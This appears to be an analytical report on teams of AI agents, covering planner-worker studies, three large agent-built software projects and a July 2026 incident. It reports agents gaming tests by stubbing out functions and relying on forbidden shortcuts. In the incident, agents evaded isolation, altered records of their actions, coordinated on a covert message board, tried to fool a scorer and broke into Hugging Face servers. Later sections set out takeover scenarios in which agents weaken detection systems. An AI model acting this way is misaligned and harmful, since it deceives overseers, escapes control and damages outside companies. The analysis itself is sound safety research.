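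**Revising the plan.** The next day, double charges have fallen to five. A new orchestrator has taken over, with notes that the check works and the early resending is fixed. It reasonably concludes that there is another cause and sends workers to look for one. An engineer who had followed the work from the start might remember that the test used one server and reopen the question. The notes give the correct test result but omit that it came from one server, so the new orchestrator has no reason to doubt the result.

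**Combining the parts.** Suppose a worker eventually notices the four lists and replaces them with a shared one. To save space, it deletes each number after ten minutes. Its change passes its own tests, as the second worker's did, but the two changes fail together because a payment resent after 15 minutes is no longer on the list.

The orchestrator could have held every fact that mattered in a tiny context, but it would have had to know on the first day which facts would matter on the third. Better notes would help, especially if they recorded how the worker obtained each result. A test of the whole system would have caught the last mistake if someone had thought to try a delay of more than ten minutes. Revising the plan would still be the hardest of the four jobs for a chain of short contexts, because a surprising result can cast doubt on any of the team's earlier work.

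### Strong planners with weak workers

Researchers can test how much the planner matters by using different models for the planner and the workers. In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split an agent into a planner that sets the next goal, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager that supplies notes from past successes. They tested it with tasks on four websites, including Amazon and Google Maps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, completed 12.3% of the tasks alone, 40.6% when it filled the planner and actor roles separately, and 44.7% when the memory manager was added. With all three roles, OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 20.4% to 47.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 36.0% to 43.6%. Using all three roles takes three model calls per step instead of one.

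Wu and colleagues then enlarged one role at a time and fitted the formula

success rate = α · log(model size) + β

A higher α means that a larger model helps more in that role.

| Role with the larger model | α |
|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 |
| All three | 15.6 |
| Actor | 12.0 |
| Memory manager | 5.6 |

Enlarging the planner raised the success rate about as steeply as enlarging the whole team. Enlarging the actor had three-quarters of the planner's effect, so the actor's size mattered too. The fit uses only a few model sizes, some of which are estimates.

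Training gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the planner alone, the actor alone, or one model that did both jobs. Averaged over the four sites, the success rate was 48% with planner-only training, 40% with actor-only training and 41% with the combined model. The planner-only version did clearly better on Amazon, about the same on Google Maps, and worse than the combined model on the education site Coursera.

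Two other studies also suggest that a team depends more on its planner than on its workers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on GAIA, a test of questions that need tools such as web search. When a planner with 8 billion parameters reasoned before acting, it scored 23.0 with workers of 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6 with workers of 32 billion. Without reasoning, it scored 7.9 with the smaller workers and 13.3 with the larger ones. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for planner–executor teams, found that a weak planner lowered the whole team's performance even when its workers were somewhat better.

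| Study | Better planner, weaker workers | Weaker planner, better workers |
|---|---|---|
| Żywot and colleagues | 23.0 | 13.3 |
| *PEAR* | about 50% | about 30% |

In the row for Żywot and colleagues, the "weaker" planner is the same model without reasoning.

These studies are weaker evidence about long projects than the table suggests. With reasoning on, the orchestrator in Żywot and colleagues' test averaged two turns and about one tool call per question. It probably solved much of each problem itself, which would explain why the size of its helpers hardly mattered. In Wu and colleagues' system, the planner sees the screen and can change the plan at every step, so its advantage may come more from constant revision than from a good first plan. Neither setup includes the hard part of the payment example, where the planner has to judge work it didn't see.

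Results with stronger models are more mixed. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all 16 pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 as planner and worker. It compared each mixed pair with what the two models would achieve at the same cost if each filled both roles itself. On software repairs, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 beat that baseline by 44 percentage points, while the reverse pairing fell 8.1 points short. Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 fell 36 points short, so an expensive planner does not guarantee a good result. On questions about financial documents, the pairing made almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues found that the planner limited the team in some fields and the worker limited it in others.

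A good plan can also fail because the agent doesn't follow it. According to *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), an agent that does all its work in a single loop has particular trouble following a plan with several levels. Running the work to match the plan helps, especially on longer tasks, but plans with several levels generally take more model calls.

### One long-horizon planner with many workers

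These results suggest that a dangerous project may need one long-horizon agent to coordinate it, while hundreds of short-horizon workers do nearly everything else. If so, the sceptics are right that someone has to understand the whole project, but wrong that extra instances add little.

Such a team is attractive because of its costs. Jiang and colleagues found that the worker cost a median of six times as much per task as the planner, largely because it read far more text. At that ratio, a planner five times as expensive raises the total cost by only about 57%. Cheaper workers can save much more than that. In the researchers' tests, mixed teams matched the best single-model team at 1.4 to 12 times lower cost.

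How long the planner's horizon has to be depends on how much of the project is coordination. Suppose coordination takes a share r of the total work, and an agent can coordinate for as long as its horizon, h. Ignoring failed steps, one planner with enough workers could then manage a project of

h / r

hours. If other agents can divide the coordination in the same way, as in HCH, a second layer of planners raises this to h / r². The table applies both formulas to agents with a two-hour horizon.

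| Share of coordination (r) | One planner | Two layers of planners |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 hours | 800 hours |
| 10% | 20 hours | 200 hours |
| 25% | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 8 hours |

If r is 5%, short-horizon agents could manage a project of several months without any long-horizon member. If it is 50%, extra layers add little, and a longer project needs a planner with a longer horizon. Nobody has measured r for agent teams, and it surely varies by task. Scanning servers needs almost no coordination, but in the payment example, a planner that checked how every worker reached its result would redo much of the work, so r would be high. The formulas also assume that an hour of coordination is no harder than an hour of ordinary work. Relay programming gives some reason to doubt that.

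The experiments don't test the middle position directly. Their stronger planners were better models in general, so the results can't separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of better reasoning. Their tasks are also far too short to need a planner that keeps track of a project for days. A direct test would keep the workers the same, use planners with different measured horizons and see whether teams with longer-horizon planners could finish longer projects.

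If the middle position is right, evaluators should look first at the horizon of the best model that could serve as planner, whichever company makes it. Its workers could be cheap models from other companies, and their horizons would matter only for subtasks that can't be divided further. Evaluators should also test the model as a planner with competent workers, because workers might prevent some of the failures that limit its horizon when it works alone. Wu and colleagues more than tripled Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate on web tasks merely by splitting the work between a planner and an actor.

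Misuse requires a different measurement because a person can do the planning. Someone who runs a criminal campaign for months can keep track of the plan, notice when a result doesn't fit and decide what each AI instance needs to know. The relevant time horizon is then that of the instances, and it may only need to be long enough for the largest piece the person can't divide.

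## Large software projects built by many coding agents

In 2026, engineers at Anthropic and at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI agents, used groups of agents on projects that would take people months, and published detailed accounts of how they did it. Their employers sell coding agents, and the engineers chose which projects to write about, so the accounts show what groups of agents can do but not how often they succeed.

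| | C compiler | Web browser | Translation of Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Cursor | Anthropic |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Claude Fable 5, before its release |
| Instances at once | 16 | about 2,000 at peak | about 64 at peak |
| Clock time | 2 weeks | 1 week for the longest run | 11 days |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | trillions of tokens, no price given | about $165,000 |
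| Size | 100,000 lines | over 1 million lines | 535,496 lines of old code |

### A C compiler by 16 instances

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes testing the limits of Opus 4.6 by having 16 instances write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. His goal was for it to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

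Each of Carlini's instances picked its own task, without an orchestrator. It finished the task and merged its changes into the shared code, and then a new session with an empty context took over. An instance claimed a task by adding a file named after the task to a shared folder. If two instances claimed the same task, Git, the tool that tracks changes to the code, forced the second one to pick another.

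The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $10 each on average. If all 16 instances ran without a break, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours. In new sessions, the agents learned the state of the project from notes and progress files left by earlier sessions.

Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and feedback. He collected existing compiler tests and added new ones when he saw the instances make new kinds of mistakes. Instances tended to spend hours running tests, so he added a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each instance always got the same sample, so it could tell whether it had broken something. The samples varied across instances and together covered all the tests.

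At first the work was easy to divide, because each instance could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each instance tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single huge program. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini made the work divisible again by using GCC, a long-established C compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were fine. If it failed, the instance could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Halving the suspects each time would find one faulty file among 64 in six rounds. Each instance could now look for a different bug in different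 files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these required an extra search.

Carlini's test is a good example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. Before it, the kernel provided useful work for about one instance, and afterwards for 16. But the method needs a finished C compiler, which is what the instances were building, so a team writing the first program of its kind couldn't use it.

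### How good the compiler is

The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, along with large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

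In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, calls the code a competent textbook design with nothing novel in it. The first major change to the code set out the basic architecture, which resembles that of existing compilers. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond them.

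John Regehr, whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, checked this more directly. Regehr (2026) reports that an earlier test had found the compiler silently mistranslating 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. He found similar errors and had OpenAI's Codex repair them. After 11 repairs, he found no further mistakes in tests with about 200,000 random programs from each tool.

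Lattner's conclusion therefore looks too pessimistic for the parts of C that these tools cover. Regehr had thought the compiler was quite possibly too specialised for its original tests to be easily repaired. He still judged that it wasn't even a useful prototype for professional compiler developers. Most of the bugs were ones a programmer might make after reading the C standard carelessly, and he expects more in the parts of C his tools don't test.

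### A browser by up to 2,000 agents

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, wanted agents to write a web browser. He first tried a single instance of Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of the work and repeatedly declared success far too early.

Lin then tried a group of equal agents that coordinated through one shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and some kept the lock too long or forgot to release it. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because most spent their time waiting. Carlini's locks worked where Lin's didn't, perhaps because each task had its own file, so an instance that found a task taken could move on at once.

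After the lock was removed, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard tasks, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Lin next put one agent in charge of everything, but it had too many duties. It stopped launching workers, did work itself and claimed the project was finished.

The final design, which Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes in detail, is a tree:

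- A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code.
- It can pass parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide their parts further.
- Planners hand tasks to workers, which each have their own copy of the code and don't communicate with one another.
- A finished worker reports back to its planner, including any concerns and surprising findings, so that the planner can change its plan.

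This is close to the recursive division that Christiano and Ought imagined, with agents in place of people. Once a run started, people could stop it but not steer it. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that most changes didn't conflict because the planners kept their tasks apart. According to the interview, Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the number of agents peaked at about 2,000, with roughly 300 on each machine.

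Lin also had to give up checking every change perfectly. When he required error-free code at all times, one typo could stall the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. An agent that reviewed and merged everyone's work became a bottleneck, so he removed it. He accepted a small, steady rate of errors, which a final pass could clean up. The system reached about 1,000 changes per hour, but this measures activity, and many of the changes may have repaired earlier mistakes.

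The agents could check their work using the official web standards, reference images of how pages should look, and the Rust compiler, which rejects many faulty programs. Even so, when Cursor announced the browser, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor fixed these problems, Willison got it running and found web pages legible but visibly faulty. Google's home page, for instance, had a huge plus sign floating near the search button. One agent had switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, while others were still working on it.

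The agents could divide the project into thousands of tasks, but they didn't correct a bad starting point. The architecture of Lin's first version couldn't grow into a full browser, which he blames on his original instructions. He also found that the system needed periodic fresh starts because agents drifted from the goal or focused too narrowly. A tree of planners kept a week-long project moving, but the experiment gives little reason to think it could replace the person who decided what to build.

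Cursor also had agents replace the framework behind its own editor's interface. The work took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. When Lin wrote about it, the new code had passed early checks but still needed careful human review.

### Translating Bun into Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the language Zig to Rust because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he and his team now work there.

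Before any instance wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for all the instances. Other instances worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory and recorded the answers in a shared file. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, which average about 370 lines.

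One instance translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers worked in separate contexts because Sumner thought an instance that had written code would be biased toward accepting it. He ran about 50 workflows like this and watched them for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions and had the instances redo the work instead of fixing the code by hand.

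Two minutes into the main run, instances were undoing each other's unfinished work with Git commands. Sumner banned those commands and later divided the 64 instances among four copies of the code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the files took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took another 12 hours. These stages were very easy to divide among instances, and they took less than a quarter of the 11 days. Most of the remaining time went to getting the program to run and pass its tests, and to cleaning up the code.

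The trickiest errors came from circular dependencies. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 parts that could be compiled separately, but some of the parts depended on each other. He had Claude decide and write down where the code involved should go, then move it. This exposed about 16,000 further errors, which the instances could divide up by part. The project needed a decision about its overall structure before more instances could help, much as the Linux kernel needed Carlini's new test.

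Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked the same way on the old program and the new one. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed the tests on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

By Bun's count, the translation still introduced 19 faults that the old version didn't have. In one case, an instance had left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. Another fault came from a Rust command that looks like its Zig equivalent but is ignored in finished versions of a program, so the code inside it ran only in development versions.

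Of the three projects, Bun still has the best evidence of quality, because people use it. Anthropic says its Claude Code agent has run on the translated version since June. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

### Tests and reference programs as planners

In all three projects, a person designed the harness and kept changing it until the agents worked well together. Each project also had a detailed description of the finished product and a way to judge parts of it automatically.

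| Project | Description of the goal | Judge of each part |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | C language, GCC's behaviour | Test suites, real programs, GCC |
| Web browser | Official web standards | Reference images, Rust compiler |
| Bun | The old Zig code | Reviewers, Rust compiler, Bun's tests |

A good set of tests does part of a planner's job, because each failing test gives an instance a definite next step. Ought's relay programmers needed such steps and often couldn't define them for themselves.

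The agents in all three projects also found ways to satisfy a check or instruction without doing the intended work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some instances replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Cursor's agents used existing software for parts of a browser they were supposed to write from scratch, because the instructions hadn't ruled this out. Carlini's compiler relied on GCC to start Linux, which he calls a cheat. He could see that shortcut, but a gap that no test covers and no person notices would remain.

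Some dangerous work has the same advantages. Agents porting an attack program to another operating system could test each part against the working original. Agents trying to evade a defender would have no such reference, and a failed test might reveal them.

### Months of work with a horizon of hours

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the translation, or around 6,000 hours. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes, that would cost $900,000. There is no such estimate for the C compiler, but Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write one as capable in six months, or about 1,000 hours.

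Both figures far exceed the models' task horizons. The table compares them using the simple version of METR's curve. Fable 5 is in the same model class as Mythos Preview, so the table uses Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours for it, which is a lower bound.

| | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Human work, roughly | 1,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Model's 50% horizon | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| Chance of doing it all as one task | 1% | 0.3% |
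| Number of pieces | 2,000 sessions | 6,778 saved changes |
| Human work per piece | 30 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Chance of success per piece | 96% | 95% |

The figures per piece are only averages, and some pieces were surely much larger. But they show why the projects don't contradict METR's horizons, which describe one agent on a task that is hard to split, whereas these projects consisted largely of pieces that one instance could finish. At a success rate of 96%, about 80 of 2,000 pieces would still fail, and if nobody noticed, the compiler probably wouldn't work. The tests exposed many of the failures, so other instances could try again.

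The projects also don't show how much the number of agents contributed to the results, because none of the engineers gave a single agent the same budget, as researchers did in the controlled comparisons. A long chain of sessions, run one at a time with the same tests, might have produced a similar compiler more slowly.

The ability of each instance clearly mattered. Carlini had used the same project to test earlier models, and Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 could not get its compiler to produce small enough code for starting Linux on x86 processors. Linux limits that code to 32 kilobytes, and the compiler's output was more than 60. The task was narrow and had a clear test, but none of the 16 instances managed it.

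## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by cooperating agents

In the three software projects, people designed the system that let agents work together. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents set up such a system themselves, without permission, and about 700 of them used it to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person planned the attack, so it shows how far agents can organise a project without human help.

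Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on how the agents organised themselves. The three researchers, who work for METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly the period from 7 to 13 July.

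The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve this way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

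OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards and meant each agent to work alone. But agents evaded their isolation, altered some of the records of their own actions, and found a way to leave messages for each other.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI starts tens of thousands of agents on the test |
| 8 July, 23:00 | One agent sets up the main message board |
| 9 July | An agent with a larger budget takes over the founder's work and starts assigning tasks |
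| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and most of those on the board join in |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

Most of the agents never found the board. But within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

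### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But agents had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that a scorer would also check how they got the flag. They started several projects to fool this check. Some agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from private data on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

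Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. By its classification, 97 were seeking information about the scorer, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 were trying to help other agents. Many gave several reasons, and some had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

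### A handover and a coordinator

About ten hours after the board's founder posted its first message, a new agent with the same task introduced itself. It had a much larger budget left and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. After reading it, the new agent decided that it did not need to inspect some software that the founder had already inspected.

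This handover, of the kind that sceptics doubt, worked well enough for the successor to start assigning work that morning. It was easier than a handover to a fresh instance with only the notes, because the founder was still running and could answer questions. The founder also passed on the group's mistaken belief about the scorer, and for the next four days neither the successor nor the hundreds of agents it directed found out that the check didn't exist. The hardest of a planner's four jobs in the payment example was revising a plan when its starting point is wrong, and this group never managed it.

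The successor wrote that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, mostly for the projects to fool the scorer, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample was small, the share among all agents could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

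The successor was the most important coordinator of these projects, but even while it was active, about 90% of assignments came from other agents. Other agents also led the Hugging Face attack, including the one that first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. The successor sent some agents to check whether Hugging Face hosted the test programs, and dropped the matter when they found no connection. The group therefore looked more like the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues imagined, in which agents find and use each other's skills directly, than like Cursor's tree of planners.

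### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

The agents developed rules for sharing work. An agent could become the owner of a shared resource, tell others to HOLD while it used the resource, or announce a plan and wait for a VETO. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner didn't answer. Another agent had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The agent with the copy looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

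Vetoes also sometimes prevented harm. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. But the same deference could lead an agent to set aside its doubts. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline.

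The rules often failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and went ahead. Others ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work. Cursor's engineers had similar trouble when they let agents of equal status lock a shared file. They solved it by appointing planners, but nobody could redesign the attacking agents' system from outside.

The agents improved their messaging system themselves, though. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. This time others copied it, and by the end of 13 July agents had sent more than 19,000 messages using mailboxes. That day, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 did, but one acted on a signed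 message without checking the signature.

### Experiments that could end an agent's run

Some of the group's projects required an agent to risk its own task. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't learn from how the scorer handled that answer. Other experiments could break the program an agent was supposed to attack, or crash the agent itself.

An early volunteer tried to make its own computer restart and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the attempt had ended the volunteer's run and warned everyone not to repeat it.

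Later, the successor appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left. One recruit had promised to run an experiment and then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. A recruiter wrote that the recruit's task was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit then ran the experiment. But the agent that had first proposed testing the scorer in this way dropped its own, more ambitious version minutes before submitting, because it put the risk to its task at over 10% and saw little benefit.

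Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, discusses these cases in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people disagree about whether the volunteers gave up anything. Many of them had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, and expected the scorer to fail them for it. Cotra answered that the agents took the risk if it would help the others a lot, but not if it would help only a little.

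These experiments explain much of what the group could do that one agent couldn't. Suppose each experiment has a 50% chance of ending the agent that runs it. An agent working alone runs two on average and learns nothing from the one that ends its run. If results appear only after the agent has finished, a lone agent learns nothing. A group with a shared record can keep experimenting as long as it has volunteers.

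A longer task horizon wouldn't give a lone agent this advantage. But a series of single agents could do the same experiments one after another if each left its results where the next could find them.

### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that "even very long-lived agents of a similar capability level" probably couldn't have reached alone. OpenAI similarly claimed that pooling work and computing power amplified the agents' capabilities well beyond those of any individual agent. The table shows how far three of the projects got by 13 July, when the investigation period ended.

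| Project | Achieved | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the scorer worked | The beginning of the command that ran it | Knowing whether it would accept a false answer |
| Replacing test programs with easier ones | Solvable versions of many programs | Getting a test to use one |
| Understanding why agents' computers restarted | An automatic, shared log of restarts | Reliable predictions |

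The work on restarts shows the group's strengths and weaknesses. Agents pooled their reports and correctly dropped an early theory that memory errors caused the restarts. Then they saw patterns that weren't there, and one told a team to prepare for a wave that didn't come as predicted. The successor appointed an owner for the problem, who made little progress, and two large waves caught the group unprepared. Another agent finally built a working log, which revealed one minor detail.

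In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. But they found nothing that helped them fool the scorer.

The agents also duplicated work. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and some agents set up a message board without knowing that others had started a different one five hours earlier.

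No experiment shows how much of the result came from cooperation. Nobody gave a single agent the same total budget or let 1,200 agents work without a board. The closest comparison is an Anthropic test that Anderson describes, in which agents searched code for security flaws. A cooperating group found about as many flaws as separate agents using the same number of tokens.

Anderson suggests that real attacks benefit more from cooperation than this test did. Agents working separately can find a flaw in one piece of code, but a real attack may need several flaws found by different agents. An attacker with many agents can also do more before defenders respond. The Hugging Face attack fits both points. An agent posted credentials it had found, others used them, and hundreds of agents joined within hours of the first success.

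### How reliable the account is

There is too much evidence for people to read. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and the contents of the message board. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse this material, and it produced well over a thousand pages.

Wijk and colleagues say that the model they used to study the agents made errors that they took some time to notice, and that there are probably others. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, so it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. About 5% of the attackers were instances of the same model. The investigators found no sign that it lied to protect those attackers, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

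The counts of agents and messages are more reliable. The investigators picked 100 random messages, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier set of transcripts had covered only about 30% of the participating agents, Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast. With that set, the investigators couldn't tell whether the holds and vetoes worked or were a kind of play-acting.

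The claim about long-lived agents is the investigators' judgement and rests on the less reliable part of the analysis. It is most convincing for the experiments that ended an agent's run, because there is a clear reason one agent couldn't have done that work.

### Did short horizons suffice?

The Hugging Face attack meets only some of the conditions that would count most strongly against the sceptics' view.

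| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Short-horizon agents | Unclear, because outsiders couldn't test the main model |
| A project lasting weeks | Five days |
| No human plan | Yes |
| People trying to stop it | Hardly at all before 13 July |

About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also gave some agents budgets for several days. Cotra wrote that the group's projects lasted several agent "lifetimes", so many agents ran for no more than a day or two of the five-day period. But a fast agent can do more than a week of human work in a day, so a short lifetime doesn't imply a short task horizon. OpenAI has withdrawn the model, so its horizon is now hard to measure.

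The result fits the middle position, that a long project needs a capable coordinator but can use many short-lived workers. The successor had a large budget and kept several projects going while other agents came and went. Activity fell sharply when the coordinators suddenly stopped on 12 July, but a large share of the workers stopped at the same moment, so it is impossible to tell which loss mattered more.

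The agents also faced little opposition. OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests, and estimates that doing so would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents waited for it to return. The attack shows that agents can break into a company that isn't yet resisting them, but it provides no evidence that they could evade a defender for weeks, which is the deepest part of the feared projects.

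The attack does support one part of the many-instances view, Redwood's argument that groups of myopic agents could be dangerous. Most of the agents were only trying to score well on a test, but their shared work led to a crime against another company.

### Other groups in 2026

This wasn't the first such group at OpenAI. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service after an outage. The rebuild erased the messages, but the team's leaders didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. A new message board appeared within days. The agents behind it came from a model whose training had overlapped with the first board, so the habit of cooperating remained after the messages were erased.

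On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that the July group had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's services. Cotra interprets OpenAI's technical report to mean that these later agents also found the old messages and finished the project to replace the test programs. If she is right, agents on one model finished a project that agents on another had started. No single agent needed a horizon as long as the project, though the newer model was also more capable.

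There is less evidence of cooperation outside OpenAI. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other instances had created. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

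Groups of agents don't always cooperate. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing a codebase had slightly different instructions, such as which programming language to convert the code to. They often tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

### Cotra's reading and the replies

Cotra's main concern is how quickly the behaviour has changed. A year earlier, a typical case of cheating was one agent spending minutes editing a test file. More recent cases lasted hours. The July agents pursued projects for five days, and she thinks some of them would have taken weeks to finish. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months before, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

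She argues that another jump of this size could lead agents to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. The agents could bring in newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them and gain influence as the company delegates more work to AI. She expects frontier agents to be able to set up the first stage of such an operation within about six months.

One reader asked how a takeover would happen, since most routes people usually imagine, such as advanced weapons or a robot coup, wouldn't be available that soon. Another answered that Cotra's six months referred only to the hidden operation, and that the rest would follow later. That reading makes the forecast more plausible, but then "more than halfway" describes how agents behave and gives little information about how much they could do.

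Another reader thought "rogue" was the wrong word for agents that were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and deception useful. The distinction matters for predicting when such an attack will happen again, because an agent that only wants to pass a test has no reason to hide from people once the test is over. Cotra says that the July agents barely considered human observers, and that the group on 19 July was so conspicuous that OpenAI shut it down quickly. She doesn't find this very reassuring, because the agents' plans came from a paper that described an automated scorer. If it had described human reviewers, she thinks, they would probably have planned to deceive people.

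In OpenAI's later tests, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. This suggests that this setup strongly affects how often agents will try such an attack, but doesn't show that it makes them less capable of carrying one out.

Patel had expected any conspiracy among AI agents to collapse because one of them would report it. The investigators found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting people, and none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of no reports would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either the chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions weren't independent. Patel thinks it more likely that they weren't independent, since the agents were nearly all copies of one model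 with almost the same instructions. Similarity usually makes a team of copies less useful, but here it may have helped keep the group together.

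## How risk assessments count instances, speed and budget

The projects a model can finish depend on how people run it. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 had about a 1% chance of writing a C compiler as a single task, yet 16 instances with good tests wrote one for $20,000. A third view is therefore that evaluators should rate the whole configuration, which includes the model, the number of instances, their speed, their budgets and how they can communicate.

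A single agent's horizon is still an input to that rating. It shows how large a task one instance can finish when the task can't be divided further, and roughly how long one planner can keep track of a project. But the horizon can stay the same even when the agent's owner multiplies its budget by a thousand.

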